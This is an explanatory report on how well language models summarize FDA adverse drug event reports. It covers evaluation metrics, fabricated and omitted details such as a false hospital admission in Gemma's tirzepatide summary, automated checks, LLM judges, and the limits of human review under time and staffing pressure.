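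The other measure was BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues designed to recognize paraphrases (*BERTScore*, 2019). BERT or a similar language model turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. For each word in one text, the program finds the most similar word in the other, then averages these similarities. It does this in both directions and combines the two averages in the same way as the F-measure. In Zhang and colleagues' example, two sentences are compared with "people like foreign cars". Older measures based on shared words scored "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars".

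These are the average scores on the poster:

| Model | Method | BERTScore | ROUGE precision | ROUGE recall | ROUGE F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long T5 Base | Fine-tuned | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| T5 Base | Prompted | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2B | Prompted | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Falconsai | Prompted | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

The fine-tuned model scored better, but its recall of 0.25 means that three quarters of the words in the human summaries were missing from its own. The machine summaries were probably much shorter than the human ones. Precision is the number of shared words divided by the length of the machine summary, and recall is the same number divided by the length of the human summary. Dividing recall by precision therefore gives a rough ratio of machine to human length, which is about a third for Long T5 and a fifth for Gemma. Summaries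 that short almost certainly leave out facts, though the scores don't measure whether those facts were important.

The team also read the summaries, and this gave a different ranking. T5 Base and Gemma 2B wrote the most readable text, although Gemma had the lowest BERTScore. The fine-tuned models repeated themselves more often, but readers who notice repetition can at least tell that something is wrong. All the models were prone to skip or misrepresent important passages of the narratives. The poster by Dowdy and colleagues doesn't report how often this happened, even for the models they tested.

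The FDA's test found no wholly invented summaries when the prompt was complete, but this is only partly reassuring because the sample was small. A model that produced none in 26 attempts could plausibly still have a true rate as high as 11 percent. When Gemma received an incomplete prompt, it invented an entire answer. The poster doesn't specify what was missing. If it was the narrative, a failed copy-and-paste could be enough to produce a summary of a nonexistent patient.

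The team concluded that prompting might give more coherent results than fine-tuning on texts from a related field, and take less time and money. It also wrote that human reviewers "must assume the responsibility of auditing and correcting" a model's output. The test is a poor guide to the error rate of today's tools, because its four models were small even in 2024 and both models the FDA has used in Elsa are far more capable. Results also depend heavily on the task and the definition of an error. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites reported hallucination rates from 1.47 to 61.6 percent.

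### Why the model's confidence gave no warning

A language model gives every possible next word (or part of a word) a probability. Dowdy and colleagues hoped low probabilities would flag unreliable passages, so that a reviewer could check those first. They found no meaningful pattern, even in the Gemma answer that was entirely fabricated.

The most likely reason is that these probabilities measure how expected a word is, not whether the report supports it. Once a model has written "He was admitted to the", the word "hospital" is almost certain to follow, even if the report mentions no hospital admission. The model would have introduced the error earlier, at "admitted", but that word is also common in accounts of severe allergic reactions. A false detail that is typical of such accounts can therefore get a higher probability than an unusual detail that is true.

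Hakim and colleagues had a similar result with adverse event reports. They trained a model to turn Japanese reports into English narratives, and drug-safety experts judged 210 of the narratives. For each word, the team calculated the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is near zero when one word has almost all the probability and rises when many words are about equally likely. The clinically accurate narratives tended to have higher entropy than the inaccurate ones, although high entropy should have pointed to errors. Hakim and colleagues suggest that the model may have been more confident in the cases it was likely to get wrong.

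Their model was also small, and other ways of measuring uncertainty might work better. But in both tests, a reviewer who checked only the passages with high measured uncertainty would have had little chance of finding the worst errors.

### From the emergency room to a hospital bed

Dowdy and colleagues printed a case that began with a 160-word narrative about a 60-year-old man. He developed a rash and his throat closed 30 minutes after an injection of tirzepatide, a diabetes drug sold as Mounjaro. He went to the emergency room, received steroids and an antihistamine, recovered and stopped taking the drug. Gemma summarized the report in 69 words and a human reviewer in 67. The whole narrative fit into the model, so truncation is unlikely to explain what went wrong.

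Dowdy and colleagues call the hospital admission in Gemma's summary a fabrication. They note that an admission and an emergency-room visit have different levels of "severity", but the FDA's term for this difference is seriousness. An admission makes an event serious, but an emergency-room visit without admission does not by itself. According to FDA's *What is a Serious Adverse Event?*, people who report such a visit should check whether the event was serious for another reason, such as being life-threatening or another important medical event. An example in the federal regulation, eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, is close to the tirzepatide case. An allergic constriction of the airways that requires intensive treatment in an emergency room can count as an important medical event.

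The tirzepatide report was already serious on such medical grounds, and Gemma's summary correctly included this and attributed the judgment to the company. The false hospital admission therefore didn't change whether the report was serious, but it added a second criterion, hospitalization. Because one event can meet several criteria, the summary doesn't contradict itself and the error stays silent, though a reader might wonder why the company relied on medical significance if the man had been hospitalized.

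The mistake could still affect the review. An obvious way for the reviewer to convey how much harm the drug did is to count the patients in the case series who needed a hospital stay, and that count would wrongly include this man. In another report, the same mistake could change whether the event is classed as serious. If a patient with a mild rash went to an emergency room and a doctor sent him home, a summary that said he was admitted would make a non-serious event appear serious. The FDA generally opens a signal file only for serious events, so the error could influence whether staff open one.

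Gemma's summary also placed the reaction after the "first dose" of tirzepatide. According to the paper, this wording did not come from the narrative and was a guess, although possibly a correct one. This unsupported inference affects the chronology. A reviewer would want to know whether the doctor had reported a reaction to the first injection or one after weeks of uneventful use.

The model omitted that the man stopped taking tirzepatide. Under the regulation, the contents of a report include whether the event abated after the patient stopped the drug. The man also received steroids and an antihistamine, which could account for his recovery, so the recovery is weak evidence about the drug. This omission therefore matters less than omitting the restart would for calvoprine.

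Gemma's summary doesn't mention other medicines or earlier illnesses either. The human reviewer wrote that the report contained no information about them. Without that statement, a reader of Gemma's summary can't tell whether the man took no other medicines, the report didn't cover them or the model left them out.

The human summary left out the brand name, the man's ethnicity and the company's reason for classing the event as serious, all of which Gemma included. The reviewer also wrote "physician" where Gemma wrote the more specific "endocrinologist". Neither summary mentions the 2.5 mg dose or the sales representative among the reporters, both of which are listed in the poster's chart of extracted facts. The human summary also used more terms than Gemma's that don't appear word for word in the narrative. Dowdy and colleagues assumed that the reviewer had judged these terms to be accurate.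 They are probably right, but they did not print the narrative, so readers cannot check the human paraphrases or the model's guess.

The team compared the facts automatically using GLiNER, a program that picks out items such as drugs, doses and symptoms from a text. It missed some of the key events and outcomes in this case, so a person had to read the narrative and the summary side by side.

### How a false summary can score 0.94

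Gemma's tirzepatide summary contained a false hospital admission, yet it scored well above the model's average on both BERTScore (0.94 compared with 0.82) and ROUGE F-measure (0.54 compared with 0.23).

A short example shows how this can happen. Suppose a human reviewer wrote about a male patient:

"The patient went to the emergency room and recovered."

One model produces the false sentence "The patient was admitted to the hospital and recovered", which shares six of its nine words with the human sentence ("the" twice, "patient", "to", "and" and "recovered"). Another produces "The man visited the emergency room and got better", which is true but shares five of nine ("the" twice, "emergency", "room" and "and"). Because all three sentences have nine words, precision, recall and F-measure are all 0.67 for the false sentence and 0.56 for the true one. ROUGE gives the words that matter most to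 a safety reviewer no more weight than "the" and "and". Counting pairs of neighbouring words doesn't identify the true sentence either, because both sentences share three of their eight pairs with the human one.

BERTScore would score the true sentence more fairly, because it can match "got better" with "recovered". But words such as "hospital" and "emergency room" appear in similar contexts, so it probably rates them as similar too. It measures how similar two sentences are in meaning, and a false sentence can be very similar to a true one.

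Reading a BERTScore of 0.94 as 94 percent can also mislead, because Zhang and colleagues found that scores fall within a narrow range in practice. They proposed rescaling them so that the average for pairs of unrelated sentences becomes zero. In an example in the software's documentation, PyPI's *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, a raw score of 0.959 becomes 0.759 after rescaling, which implies that unrelated English sentences score about 0.83 on average. If the FDA team used the same setting without rescaling, its 0.94 would be about 0.64 when rescaled. Gemma's average of 0.82 would then be no better than that of unrelated sentences, which is hard to reconcile with its ROUGE precision of 0.73. The team may have used a different setting, and the poster doesn't specify one.

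More fundamentally, both measures compare the machine summary only with a human summary, not with the report. ROUGE precision therefore can't distinguish a correct addition from an invented one. It fell when Gemma correctly mentioned the man's ethnicity and when it added the unsupported word "first", because the human reviewer had included neither.

The human summary is not a perfect standard either. Maynez and colleagues checked journalists' one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles and found that 77 percent contained something the article did not support, mostly because the journalists had added background knowledge. Hakim and colleagues asked bilingual experts to check the human translations in their data, and the experts found errors too.

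Maynez and colleagues also measured how well the scores tracked faithfulness, meaning whether the article supported the summary. On a scale where 0 is no correlation and 1 is a perfect one, the single-word version of ROUGE reached 0.197 and BERTScore reached 0.190. Software that estimated whether one text logically supports the other reached 0.431, which is better but still far from reliable. These figures come from older models and news articles, but similar criticism continues with newer models. *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (2026), a Belgian hospital study, says in its background section that automated metrics often fail to capture clinical relevance and safety.

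ROUGE and BERTScore are still useful for comparing versions of a model during development, and a very low score can indicate a serious problem. But a high score is not evidence that a summary is safe to use in a causality assessment.

### One error repeated across a case series

People also make mistakes in summaries. The difference between those mistakes and a model's occasional false admission becomes clearer when a reviewer combines many summaries into a case series.

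Suppose that of the 20 patients in the calvoprine series, 6 were admitted to a hospital, 8 went to an emergency room and then home, and 6 needed neither. A model that recorded every emergency-room visit as an admission would report 14 admissions instead of 6. The review document would then state that most patients were admitted, when fewer than a third were.

Suppose several people summarize the same reports, and each confuses the two outcomes in one case out of ten, in either direction. On average, they would miss 0.6 of the 6 real admissions and add 0.8 false ones, for a total of 6.2. The actual count would usually be within one or two patients of the truth. Statisticians call the model's mistake systematic error, or bias, and the people's mistakes random error, or noise. A larger series reduces the effect of noise but not of bias. With 200 cases in the same proportions, the model would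 still count 70 percent as admissions, and readers might trust the figure more because it came from so many patients.

Some evidence suggests that models' errors cluster. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* tested summaries of reports on a procedure that removes clots from the arteries of stroke patients. About 45 percent of the hallucinations were about which side of the body the vessel was on, and another 31 percent were about which vessel the doctors had reopened. The researchers think this is partly because the reports mention sides and vessels so often. Clustered errors don't necessarily create a bias, since writing "left" for "right" and "right" for "left" could balance out. Errors about outcomes are more worrying. In at least one case, a model described a successful procedure as unsuccessful, and if a model did this regularly, the treatment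 would look worse than it was.

Human errors are not always independent, however. If one reviewer reads the whole calvoprine series and counts every emergency-room visit as an admission, the result is as biased as the model's. Reviewers who learned from the same instructions can also share a misunderstanding. Models, meanwhile, are not perfectly consistent. The same model may handle "emergency room" correctly but misread "ER", or give a different answer when someone repeats the question.

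Random errors also don't cancel out when the fact is rare. Suppose only one of the 34 reports that meet the case definition describes a positive rechallenge. If readers wrongly find one in 5 percent of the other 33, they will add between one and two false cases on average, more than the number of real ones. If they miss the real one, no other case makes up for it. One well-documented rechallenge can be enough to support a causal link, so a single silent error by a person or a model can change the conclusion.

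Consistent errors are at least easier to search for. Once someone finds that a model confuses emergency-room visits with admissions, the FDA can check that model's other summaries for the same mistake, if it recorded which model wrote each one.

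## How often language models make such errors, and which ones software catches

The FDA's 2024 poster gives no error rate, so the available figures come from other groups. Some of these groups tested models on adverse event reports, but the models were translating the reports or assessing causality, not writing the kind of summary an FDA reviewer would read. The best source for a sentence-by-sentence count of fabrications and omissions is a study of notes on doctors' consultations.

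### Errors in machine-written adverse event narratives

Hakim and colleagues took their 210 Japanese reports from GSK's safety database and gave priority to serious cases. Two drug-safety experts compared each machine-written English narrative with a reference translation, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. The experts recorded a type of error as present if it occurred even once in a narrative.

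| Type of error | Share of the 210 narratives |
|---|---|
| Wrong or missing adverse event, or wrong outcome | 71% |
| Wrong date or time | 64% |
| Wrong drug name or drug information | 60% |
| Wrong interval between taking the drug and the event | 23% |
| Wrong dose | 16% |
| Error about stopping or restarting the drug | 6% |

The experts considered only 35 percent of the narratives clinically accurate. In 49 percent, the model had added safety information that the source did not contain, and in 9 percent the experts rated the addition as significant. They found 39 percent fully complete, but in 10 percent the gaps were large enough to change how a reader would interpret the case.

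These rates are probably far too high for a current model that summarizes English text. The model tested, mT5-XL, was small enough to run on a private server and had to translate as well as write. Bilingual experts accepted only 60 percent of the human translations as correct, although they were answering a somewhat different question from the experts who judged the model.

The low figure for errors about stopping or restarting a drug is only limited reassurance, because many reports contain nothing on the subject. *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a positive rechallenge in 6,228 of about 1.48 million FDA reports from 2024, or 0.4 percent. A model could misread most restarts and still have a low error rate across all reports.

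### Fabrications and omissions in clinical notes

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had a 2023 version of GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of 25 primary care consultations. They tried 18 set-ups, which differed mainly in their prompts, and produced 450 notes. Two doctors from a group of 50 compared each note with its transcript sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician resolved disagreements. An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

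Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47 percent) contained something the transcript did not support, and 44 percent of these errors were major. Of 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, the notes wrongly left out 1,712 (3.45 percent), and 17 percent of these omissions were major. About 30 percent of the unsupported sentences were negation errors, which contradicted what the patient or doctor had said, and another 10 percent were errors about causes. Both kinds would be especially harmful in a causality assessment.

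These per-sentence percentages understate the risk per note, because a note has about 29 sentences and a transcript about 110. There was roughly one major fabrication for every five notes and two major omissions for every three. Major omissions outnumbered major fabrications by more than three to one because omissions were so much more common overall, although a single fabrication was more likely to be major, as Asgari and colleagues emphasize.

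The average also includes some poor prompts. The set-up that did best on omissions made no major ones in 25 notes, though it made two major fabrications. However, the team, which was developing its own note-writing product, refined its prompts on the same 25 consultations it used to test them, so results on new consultations would probably be worse. Because the sample was only 25 notes, the true share with a major omission could plausibly be as high as 11 percent.

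People make these errors too. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study in which human-written notes averaged one error and four omissions. Their own GPT-4 notes averaged 0.4 fabrications and 3.8 omissions, though the two studies had different judges, who may have counted differently. Doctors did better than the model in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, which compared summaries for the transfer of emergency patients. The doctors' summaries received the top mark for correctness in 91 percent of ratings, and the model's in 65 percent. By contrast, *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a study of radiology reports and clinical records in which 45 percent of machine summaries were comparable to the experts' and 36 percent were better.

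Some models hallucinate much more often than GPT-4. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, the study of stroke procedures, reported hallucination rates between 23 and 25 percent.

### What carries over to the FDA's reports

The kinds of error found in clinical notes are likely to appear in summaries of adverse event narratives too, but there are good reasons not to assume they will occur at the same rates.

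Medical consultations and adverse event narratives differ in length and density. A consultation contains greetings, repetition and small talk that a note should leave out. The tirzepatide narrative in the FDA's test had only 160 words, and a company employee had probably condensed the story. A model has less text to keep track of in such a narrative, but each sentence it drops is more likely to matter.

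Error rates may also depend on who wrote the source. An adverse event narrative may come from a patient, a nurse or a sales representative, and may combine an original report with later corrections. In *Does one size fit all?*, Fong, Adams and colleagues (2024) measured how well four small models predicted sentences from incident reports by hospital staff, which also mix medical and everyday language. Models trained on medical text tended to do better with clinical accounts, while a general model did better with colloquial ones. Larger models may have closed this gap, but an average error rate could still hide a higher rate for reports by patients.

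Doctors and FDA reviewers also differ in which facts they consider important. The exact date of the first tablet may hardly matter to a doctor whose patient has recovered, so Asgari and colleagues might have called its omission minor. But it could be the most important fact in the report for a reviewer who has to decide whether the drug came before the injury.

Few studies avoid these problems. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* describes a review of 30 studies of medical summarization. Only two of the 30 tested a model on data from an outside institution, and only one analysed the risk to patients.

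### A harder task: judging the cause

Judging whether a drug caused an event requires clinical reasoning as well as accurate reading, so a model that disagrees with experts hasn't necessarily made the kind of error that would appear in a summary. But some of the disagreements in recent studies come from how the model read the report.

*Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2 with human assessors on 723 FAERS cases, using the Naranjo scale. One question on the scale is whether the event appeared after the patient took the drug. The assessors answered "unknown", which scores zero, in 99 percent of cases because the reports lacked treatment dates. GPT-5.2 often answered "yes", which scores two points, and matched the assessors in only 64 percent of cases. This inference is unsupported, and the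 two extra points can raise a case's score from 3 to 5, which changes its rating from "possible" to "probable".

The model also made the opposite error, giving no credit in 247 cases for objective evidence that the assessors had accepted. It agreed with them 74 percent of the time on whether something other than the drug could have caused the event, but much of that agreement was by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.18, on a scale where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

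Ha and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two smaller models on 55 FAERS cases with 337 suspected drugs. Three experts rated each drug on the World Health Organization's causality scale, and the models matched the majority rating 58 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the model and prompt. But the experts had rated 61 percent of the drugs "unlikely" causes, so a program that always answered "unlikely" would have beaten the weakest combination of model and prompt. The most accurate combination recognized unlikely causes well (an F-measure of 0.90) but possible causes poorly (0.29). The experts had also failed to reach the required level of agreement in a first trial and had to discuss their criteria before the study began.

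Lopez and colleagues reported 79 percent agreement with experts on the final category. Four AI agents gathered and assessed the evidence, but a junior assessor read their reasoning and assigned the scores, so the result measures a person and software working together. All three teams also used text assembled from coded fields instead of real narratives.

In line with this pattern, *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (Kim, Oh and Jeong, 2026) reviewed 83 studies and found that models performed more consistently when they extracted or classified information than when they had to reason about it. Most of the studies looked back at existing data or only tested whether an idea could work.

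### How one setting raised agreement from 45 to 72 percent

A setting called temperature controls how often a language model departs from the most likely next word. If the model gives a word probability p, the software replaces this with a value proportional to p^(1/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose "probable" has a probability of 80 percent and "possible" 20 percent. At a temperature of 1, these stay the same. At 0.5, "probable" rises to 94 percent, and at 2 it falls to 67 percent. At 0, the software always picks the most likely word.

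At temperature 0, GPT-5.2 put 45 of 100 sampled cases in the same category as the human assessors. It rated 31 of the 100 "probable", a category the assessors had not used at all. Heckmann and colleagues then had a program search for a suitable temperature for each case, and agreement rose to 72 percent.

These results don't show that the FDA could get the same improvement by adjusting its software. No single temperature worked better than the others across all cases. The program chose temperatures using a score for how closely the model's answers and reasoning matched those of the assessors, which a reviewer with a new report would not have. With a different scoring formula, agreement reached only 61 to 64 percent, and the paper describes no test of the chosen temperatures on new cases.

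The result does reveal a problem with reproducibility. For agreement to rise by 27 points, at least 27 of the 100 cases must have changed category, even though the model, prompt and report were the same. Fixing the temperature at 0 doesn't fully solve this. When Ha and colleagues did so and ran every assessment five times, agreement between the runs ranged from 0.73 to 0.92 on a scale similar to Cohen's kappa.

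A model's average error rate can therefore stay the same while the errors occur in different reports. If a reviewer rated the calvoprine case "possible" after reading a summary, and a colleague generated the summary again a month later, the new version might include the restart that the first left out. The FDA would need the original summary to see what the reviewer relied on. A record of the model version, prompt and temperature would help explain the difference, but might not be enough to reproduce that summary.

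### Comparing drugs, dates and outcomes

Software can compare a finished summary with its report before anyone relies on it. Hakim and colleagues built such a check, which they call a guardrail, for drug names. Their program searches the source and the machine-written narrative for every name in GSK's drug dictionary. It treats a brand name and its generic as the same drug, then lists any drug that appears in only one text. Cases with a mismatch leave normal processing so that a person or another program can correct them.

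In 20 randomly selected cases, the guardrail caught every drug name that the model had invented. It missed some misspellings because the narrative also spelled the name correctly elsewhere, and the program raised no alarm once it found the correct version. A similar check for adverse events, using MedDRA terms, was much less useful. Many terms had no match even in the human translations, perhaps because people often describe symptoms in ordinary words.

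The same method could work for dates, doses and outcomes. The program would extract each item from both texts, convert them to a common format and compare them. It could also check the summary against the report's coded fields. If these did not list a hospital stay for the man who took tirzepatide, the program could have flagged the false hospital admission in Gemma's summary.

Such a comparison is good at finding new, missing or different items, but it can miss errors in how the items relate to each other. If a summary swapped the dates of the calvoprine patient's first and second exposures, both dates would still be in both texts. "History of hepatitis C" and "no history of hepatitis C" contain the same medical term, so the program would also need to recognize negation. It would miss the omission of a bottle of vodka a day unless someone had put alcohol on the list of things to look for.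 Because a good summary leaves out irrelevant details, a program that flagged every missing drug would raise many false alarms.

### Source links

A source link connects a statement in the summary to the passage in the report that supports it. If the summary gives a liver enzyme level but the report has no test results, there is no supporting passage to link to. Software can catch invented quotations by checking that each quoted passage occurs in the report, but someone still has to judge whether the passage supports the statement.

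That judgment is necessary because a claim can cite a real passage and still be false or exaggerated. *Confident but unsupported*, a study of models that assess liver injury from drugs, warns that an answer can cite valid records and still overstate indirect evidence. For example, a summary might link "He recovered after stopping calvoprine" to a sentence that reads only "He recovered." A reviewer would notice the unsupported inference by reading the linked sentence carefully, but not by checking only that the link existed.

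Links do not reveal omissions, because a missing statement has no link. A summary could leave out the woman's positive rechallenge and still have a correct link for every sentence.

To find omissions, a program could highlight every sentence in the report that no statement in the summary cites. The doctors who worked for Asgari and colleagues found omissions in much the same way, by checking whether each relevant sentence in the transcript was in the note. This would be practical for a short narrative, although the reviewer would then be reading a good part of the original.

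### Fixed templates with a "not reported" value

A template requires the model to fill in the same fields for every report, such as other medicines, alcohol use, time to onset, and what happened when the patient stopped or restarted the drug. If the report has no information for a field, the model must write "not reported". With a template, Gemma's tirzepatide summary would have had to include either the man's other medicines or "not reported". Software can easily reject a summary with an empty field.

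The wording of the instructions seems to matter as much as the template. In one series of tests, Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 fill in a fixed structure and write "not mentioned" where necessary. With the first version of the instructions, GPT-4 made 61 major omissions in 25 notes. It made none after the team clarified which headings to use and added detailed writing rules, such as including every important negative finding and preserving quantities.

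A template doesn't prevent the omission of facts it has no field for. If the designers forgot to include a field for restarting the drug, a summary could fill every field and still omit the strongest evidence in the case. The model can also write "not reported" when the information is there, which makes an omission look like the result of a careful check. Or it can fill the field with a guess. GPT-5.2 often assumed that the event had followed the drug, even though the Naranjo scale lets an assessor answer "unknown".

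### Uncertainty scores

People can't check every summary, so it would help if software sent them the ones most likely to be wrong. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* proposes giving each statement a confidence score and flagging or hiding those below a threshold. It is hard to find a score that tracks errors, however. Word probabilities didn't track them in the FDA's test, and in the study by Hakim and colleagues, higher probabilities went with more errors.

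Hakim and colleagues had more success with a score for whole documents. The program turns each incoming text into a list of numbers and scores it by its distance from the most similar reports the model saw in training. A high score means the text may not be an adverse event report. The team tested this on real reports and 25 other texts, including Wikipedia articles and fake case reports. If one real report and one other text were picked at random, the program would score the other text higher about 80 percent of the time. This check could stop a model from summarizing a file uploaded by mistake, but it can't detect errors in the summary of a genuine report.

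Another approach is to run the model several times and send a case to a person if the answers differ. This can catch errors that appear in only some runs, such as a hospital admission mentioned in one of five summaries, but it misses errors that the model makes every time. In the tests by Ha and colleagues, the most consistent combination was the one that did so badly with "possible" causes, so consistent answers are weak evidence that the model is right.

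### A second model as judge

A second model can check the summary against the report. It would split the summary into separate claims and look for support for each one in the report, which should expose fabrications and unsupported inferences. It would then list the important facts in the report and check whether the summary includes them, which should expose omissions. Unlike a program that matches terms, a second model can in principle detect a missing "not" or two exposures in the wrong order.

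*Using large language models for safety-related table summarization in clinical study reports* (Landman, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest, organized by Pfizer, in which six companies built systems to summarize tables of safety results from clinical trials. GPT-4 did part of the scoring. It counted the facts in the original human-written text and then how many of them the machine-written text also contained. If it found 15 of 20, the score was 0.75. This score measures omissions, but it would not fall if a summary added an invented fact. Pfizer therefore also had people check each claim against the tables, and the systems differed more on this check than in their ROUGE scores.

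*Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework* (Lu, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which GPT-4o looked for skin reactions to cancer drugs in medical records and a separate "critic" prompt checked its reasoning. Reviewers who saw the results and the supporting excerpts identified 91 percent of the patients with reactions, compared with 79 percent for reviewers who worked without them. Each group had only two reviewers, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the critic prompt.

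*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* shows how many errors can remain after such checks. When models with different roles worked together on stroke cases, the average hallucination rate fell from 33.6 to 20.6 percent and the omission rate from 38.5 to 24.5 percent. Both rates fell by more than a third, but the remaining errors would need another safeguard.

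A judge is most likely to miss the errors it would have made itself. If the summarizing model and the judge both treat an emergency-room visit as an admission, the judge will approve the mistake. Using a different model as the judge should reduce this risk, though models trained on similar texts may make some of the same mistakes. The judge can also reject correct statements, so someone has to measure its errors too. Asgari and colleagues suggest that clinicians supervise it by inspecting a sample of the outputs.

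### Whether better models will remove the problem

Models have improved. The study that counted errors in human-written notes also tested BART, an older model, which made 3.9 errors per note. GPT-4 averaged 0.4 fabrications on consultations from the same collection. Heckmann and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 agreed with human assessors more often on every Naranjo question than the best medical model had in an earlier study. The most detailed error counts come from models that are now several years old, so current ones would probably make fewer simple mistakes.

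But a newer model is not always more accurate at a particular task. In tests by Ha and colleagues, the best results came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a light model last updated in June 2025, not from GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in 2026. How people use a model can matter more than which one they choose. When Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 extract a list of facts before writing each note, the number of major fabrications across 25 notes rose to 25, from 4 with an earlier prompt.

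*Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* cites tests in which prompts designed to provoke hallucinations led frontier models to fabricate clinical details 50 to 82 percent of the time. Ordinary adverse event reports aren't designed to deceive, so these figures don't estimate the FDA's error rate. The paper also cites an experiment closer to everyday work, in which six models using electronic health records often failed to notice that a record belonged to the wrong patient.

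Omissions may be the hardest errors to eliminate, because which facts matter depends on the question the summary is used to answer. A summary written for the weekly screening could reasonably skip the calvoprine patient's virus tests, but a reviewer who later used it to judge the cause would need them. A more capable model can choose better only if someone specifies what the summary is for.

How much accuracy is enough also depends on the number of reports. FAERS received more than two million reports in 2025. If the FDA summarized all of them and only one summary in a thousand contained a serious error, over 2,000 summaries from that year would have serious errors.

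## What human oversight requires, and whether reviewers catch errors

Every language model tested so far makes some errors, so the FDA depends on its staff to find them. In *Does generative AI mean the “end of history” for pharmacovigilance automation?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), four FDA scientists, recommend "trust but verify". Software would do the routine, well-defined steps, and experts would check its output wherever the work requires judgment. They warn that a summary can read well and still omit clinically important details or overstate the evidence that a drug was the cause. Whether experts notice such errors depends on what the agency asks them to do and how much time it allows.

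### Approving, monitoring and signing

The phrase "human in the loop" covers very different jobs. In one, an approver reads each summary and accepts, corrects or rejects it before anyone relies on it. A reviewer who compares the calvoprine patient's report with its summary is doing this job.

A monitor watches summaries as they are produced, examines some of them and steps in when something looks wrong. An agentic system that processes large numbers of reports would probably have a monitor, because nobody could approve its output fast enough to keep up. By the time the monitor finds an error, colleagues may already have used the summary.

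The Signatory Authority signs a document that other people prepared. When deciding on calvoprine's liver injury, they read a memorandum and would rarely have a reason to open the woman's narrative.

Human oversight here means that a named person can check, reject and correct an AI output before it takes effect, and is accountable for the result. An approver can meet this standard for each summary. A monitor can stop a faulty system but doesn't oversee individual summaries. A signer is accountable for the result but adds no protection against silent errors unless someone else has already compared the summaries with the reports.

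A reviewer might properly approve 20 summaries in a day. Given 500, the same reviewer would have to check a few and accept the rest. That is a different job, but the reviewer's title might not change, and the record might still show 500 approvals.

### Four premises behind "a human reviews it"

The argument "a human reviews the summary, so the decision is safe" has four unstated premises:

- the reviewer can see the report behind the summary
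- the reviewer has time to read it
- the reviewer notices errors
- the reviewer can overrule the tool

If any of these four conditions is false, a silent error can get through. At the FDA, the weak points are probably reviewers' time and their ability to notice errors, because staff can already open the reports and are free to disregard Elsa.

### Seeing the report

FDA reviewers can open the full narratives but may not always do so. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, a 2025 experiment, 308 US adults each answered eight factual questions with the help of AI answers, some of them deliberately wrong. One question was whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. When an answer came with three links to sources, participants opened at least one in only 22 to 28 percent of cases.

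The links still reduced participants' agreement with wrong answers, from 78 percent to 68 percent. Adding a written explanation raised agreement to 83 percent without links and 77 percent with them. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong unaided, so not all of this agreement came from trust in the AI. But some participants said that links made an answer more credible simply by being there, so a source link in a summary could reassure a reviewer who never clicks on it.

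The participants were paid volunteers answering trivia questions, with nothing at stake. A safety reviewer has a professional duty to get the case right, and has one report to check instead of several web pages. Reviewers probably open sources more often than the volunteers did, but the FDA didn't say how often in its announcements of its tools.

The source reports also become harder to access as a summary moves up the agency. A Safety Lead who reads a paragraph about 20 calvoprine patients would have to look up 20 reports to check it.

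### Having time to read it

Checking a summary against a short report takes very little time. At 240 words a minute, the 160-word tirzepatide narrative in the FDA's 2024 test takes 40 seconds to read, and Gemma's 69-word summary takes 17. A reviewer who relied on the summary would save 23 seconds but wrongly believe that the patient had been admitted to hospital. A summary saves much more time when a report is long, for example because it includes hospital records, but there is also more information the model could leave out.

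Correcting a draft takes time too. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 online conversations between patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers built software that compares AI-drafted replies with real ones, and concluded that doctors may spend more time editing a draft than writing the reply themselves. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes from speech, cites simulations in which clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each note.

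The FDA has fewer people to do this checking than it had two years ago. HHS dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and began to rehire some the next month, according to Athni, who warns that such cuts can suddenly reduce the agency's capacity to verify what Elsa writes. In the summer of 2026, officials said the FDA wanted to hire about 2,200 people. By the end of September, BioSpace reports, the drug center had gained a net 10 employees and the biologics center had lost 36. A lawyer who advises FDA-regulated companies told Bilodeau in November that the shortages were unlikely to ease soon (*The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, 2026). An FDA spokesperson told BioSpace that hiring was a top priority and was up more than 260 percent from 2025. These figures cover the whole agency or a whole center, so the change among drug-safety reviewers could be larger or smaller.

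A shortage of staff is arguably the best reason to use the tools. If summaries save time on routine reports, reviewers can spend it on the few that matter, as long as managers don't use the saved hours to justify a smaller team or a larger caseload.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice to pathologists, notes that earlier research gave conflicting results on whether time pressure increases automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much. But even reviewers who stay skeptical under pressure have time to open fewer reports.

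### Noticing the error

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and search less for evidence against it. According to the research summary in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), it can lead people to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because the software didn't point it out. For example, a reviewer might accept a false hospital admission in a summary, or not think to ask about alcohol because the summary doesn't mention it.

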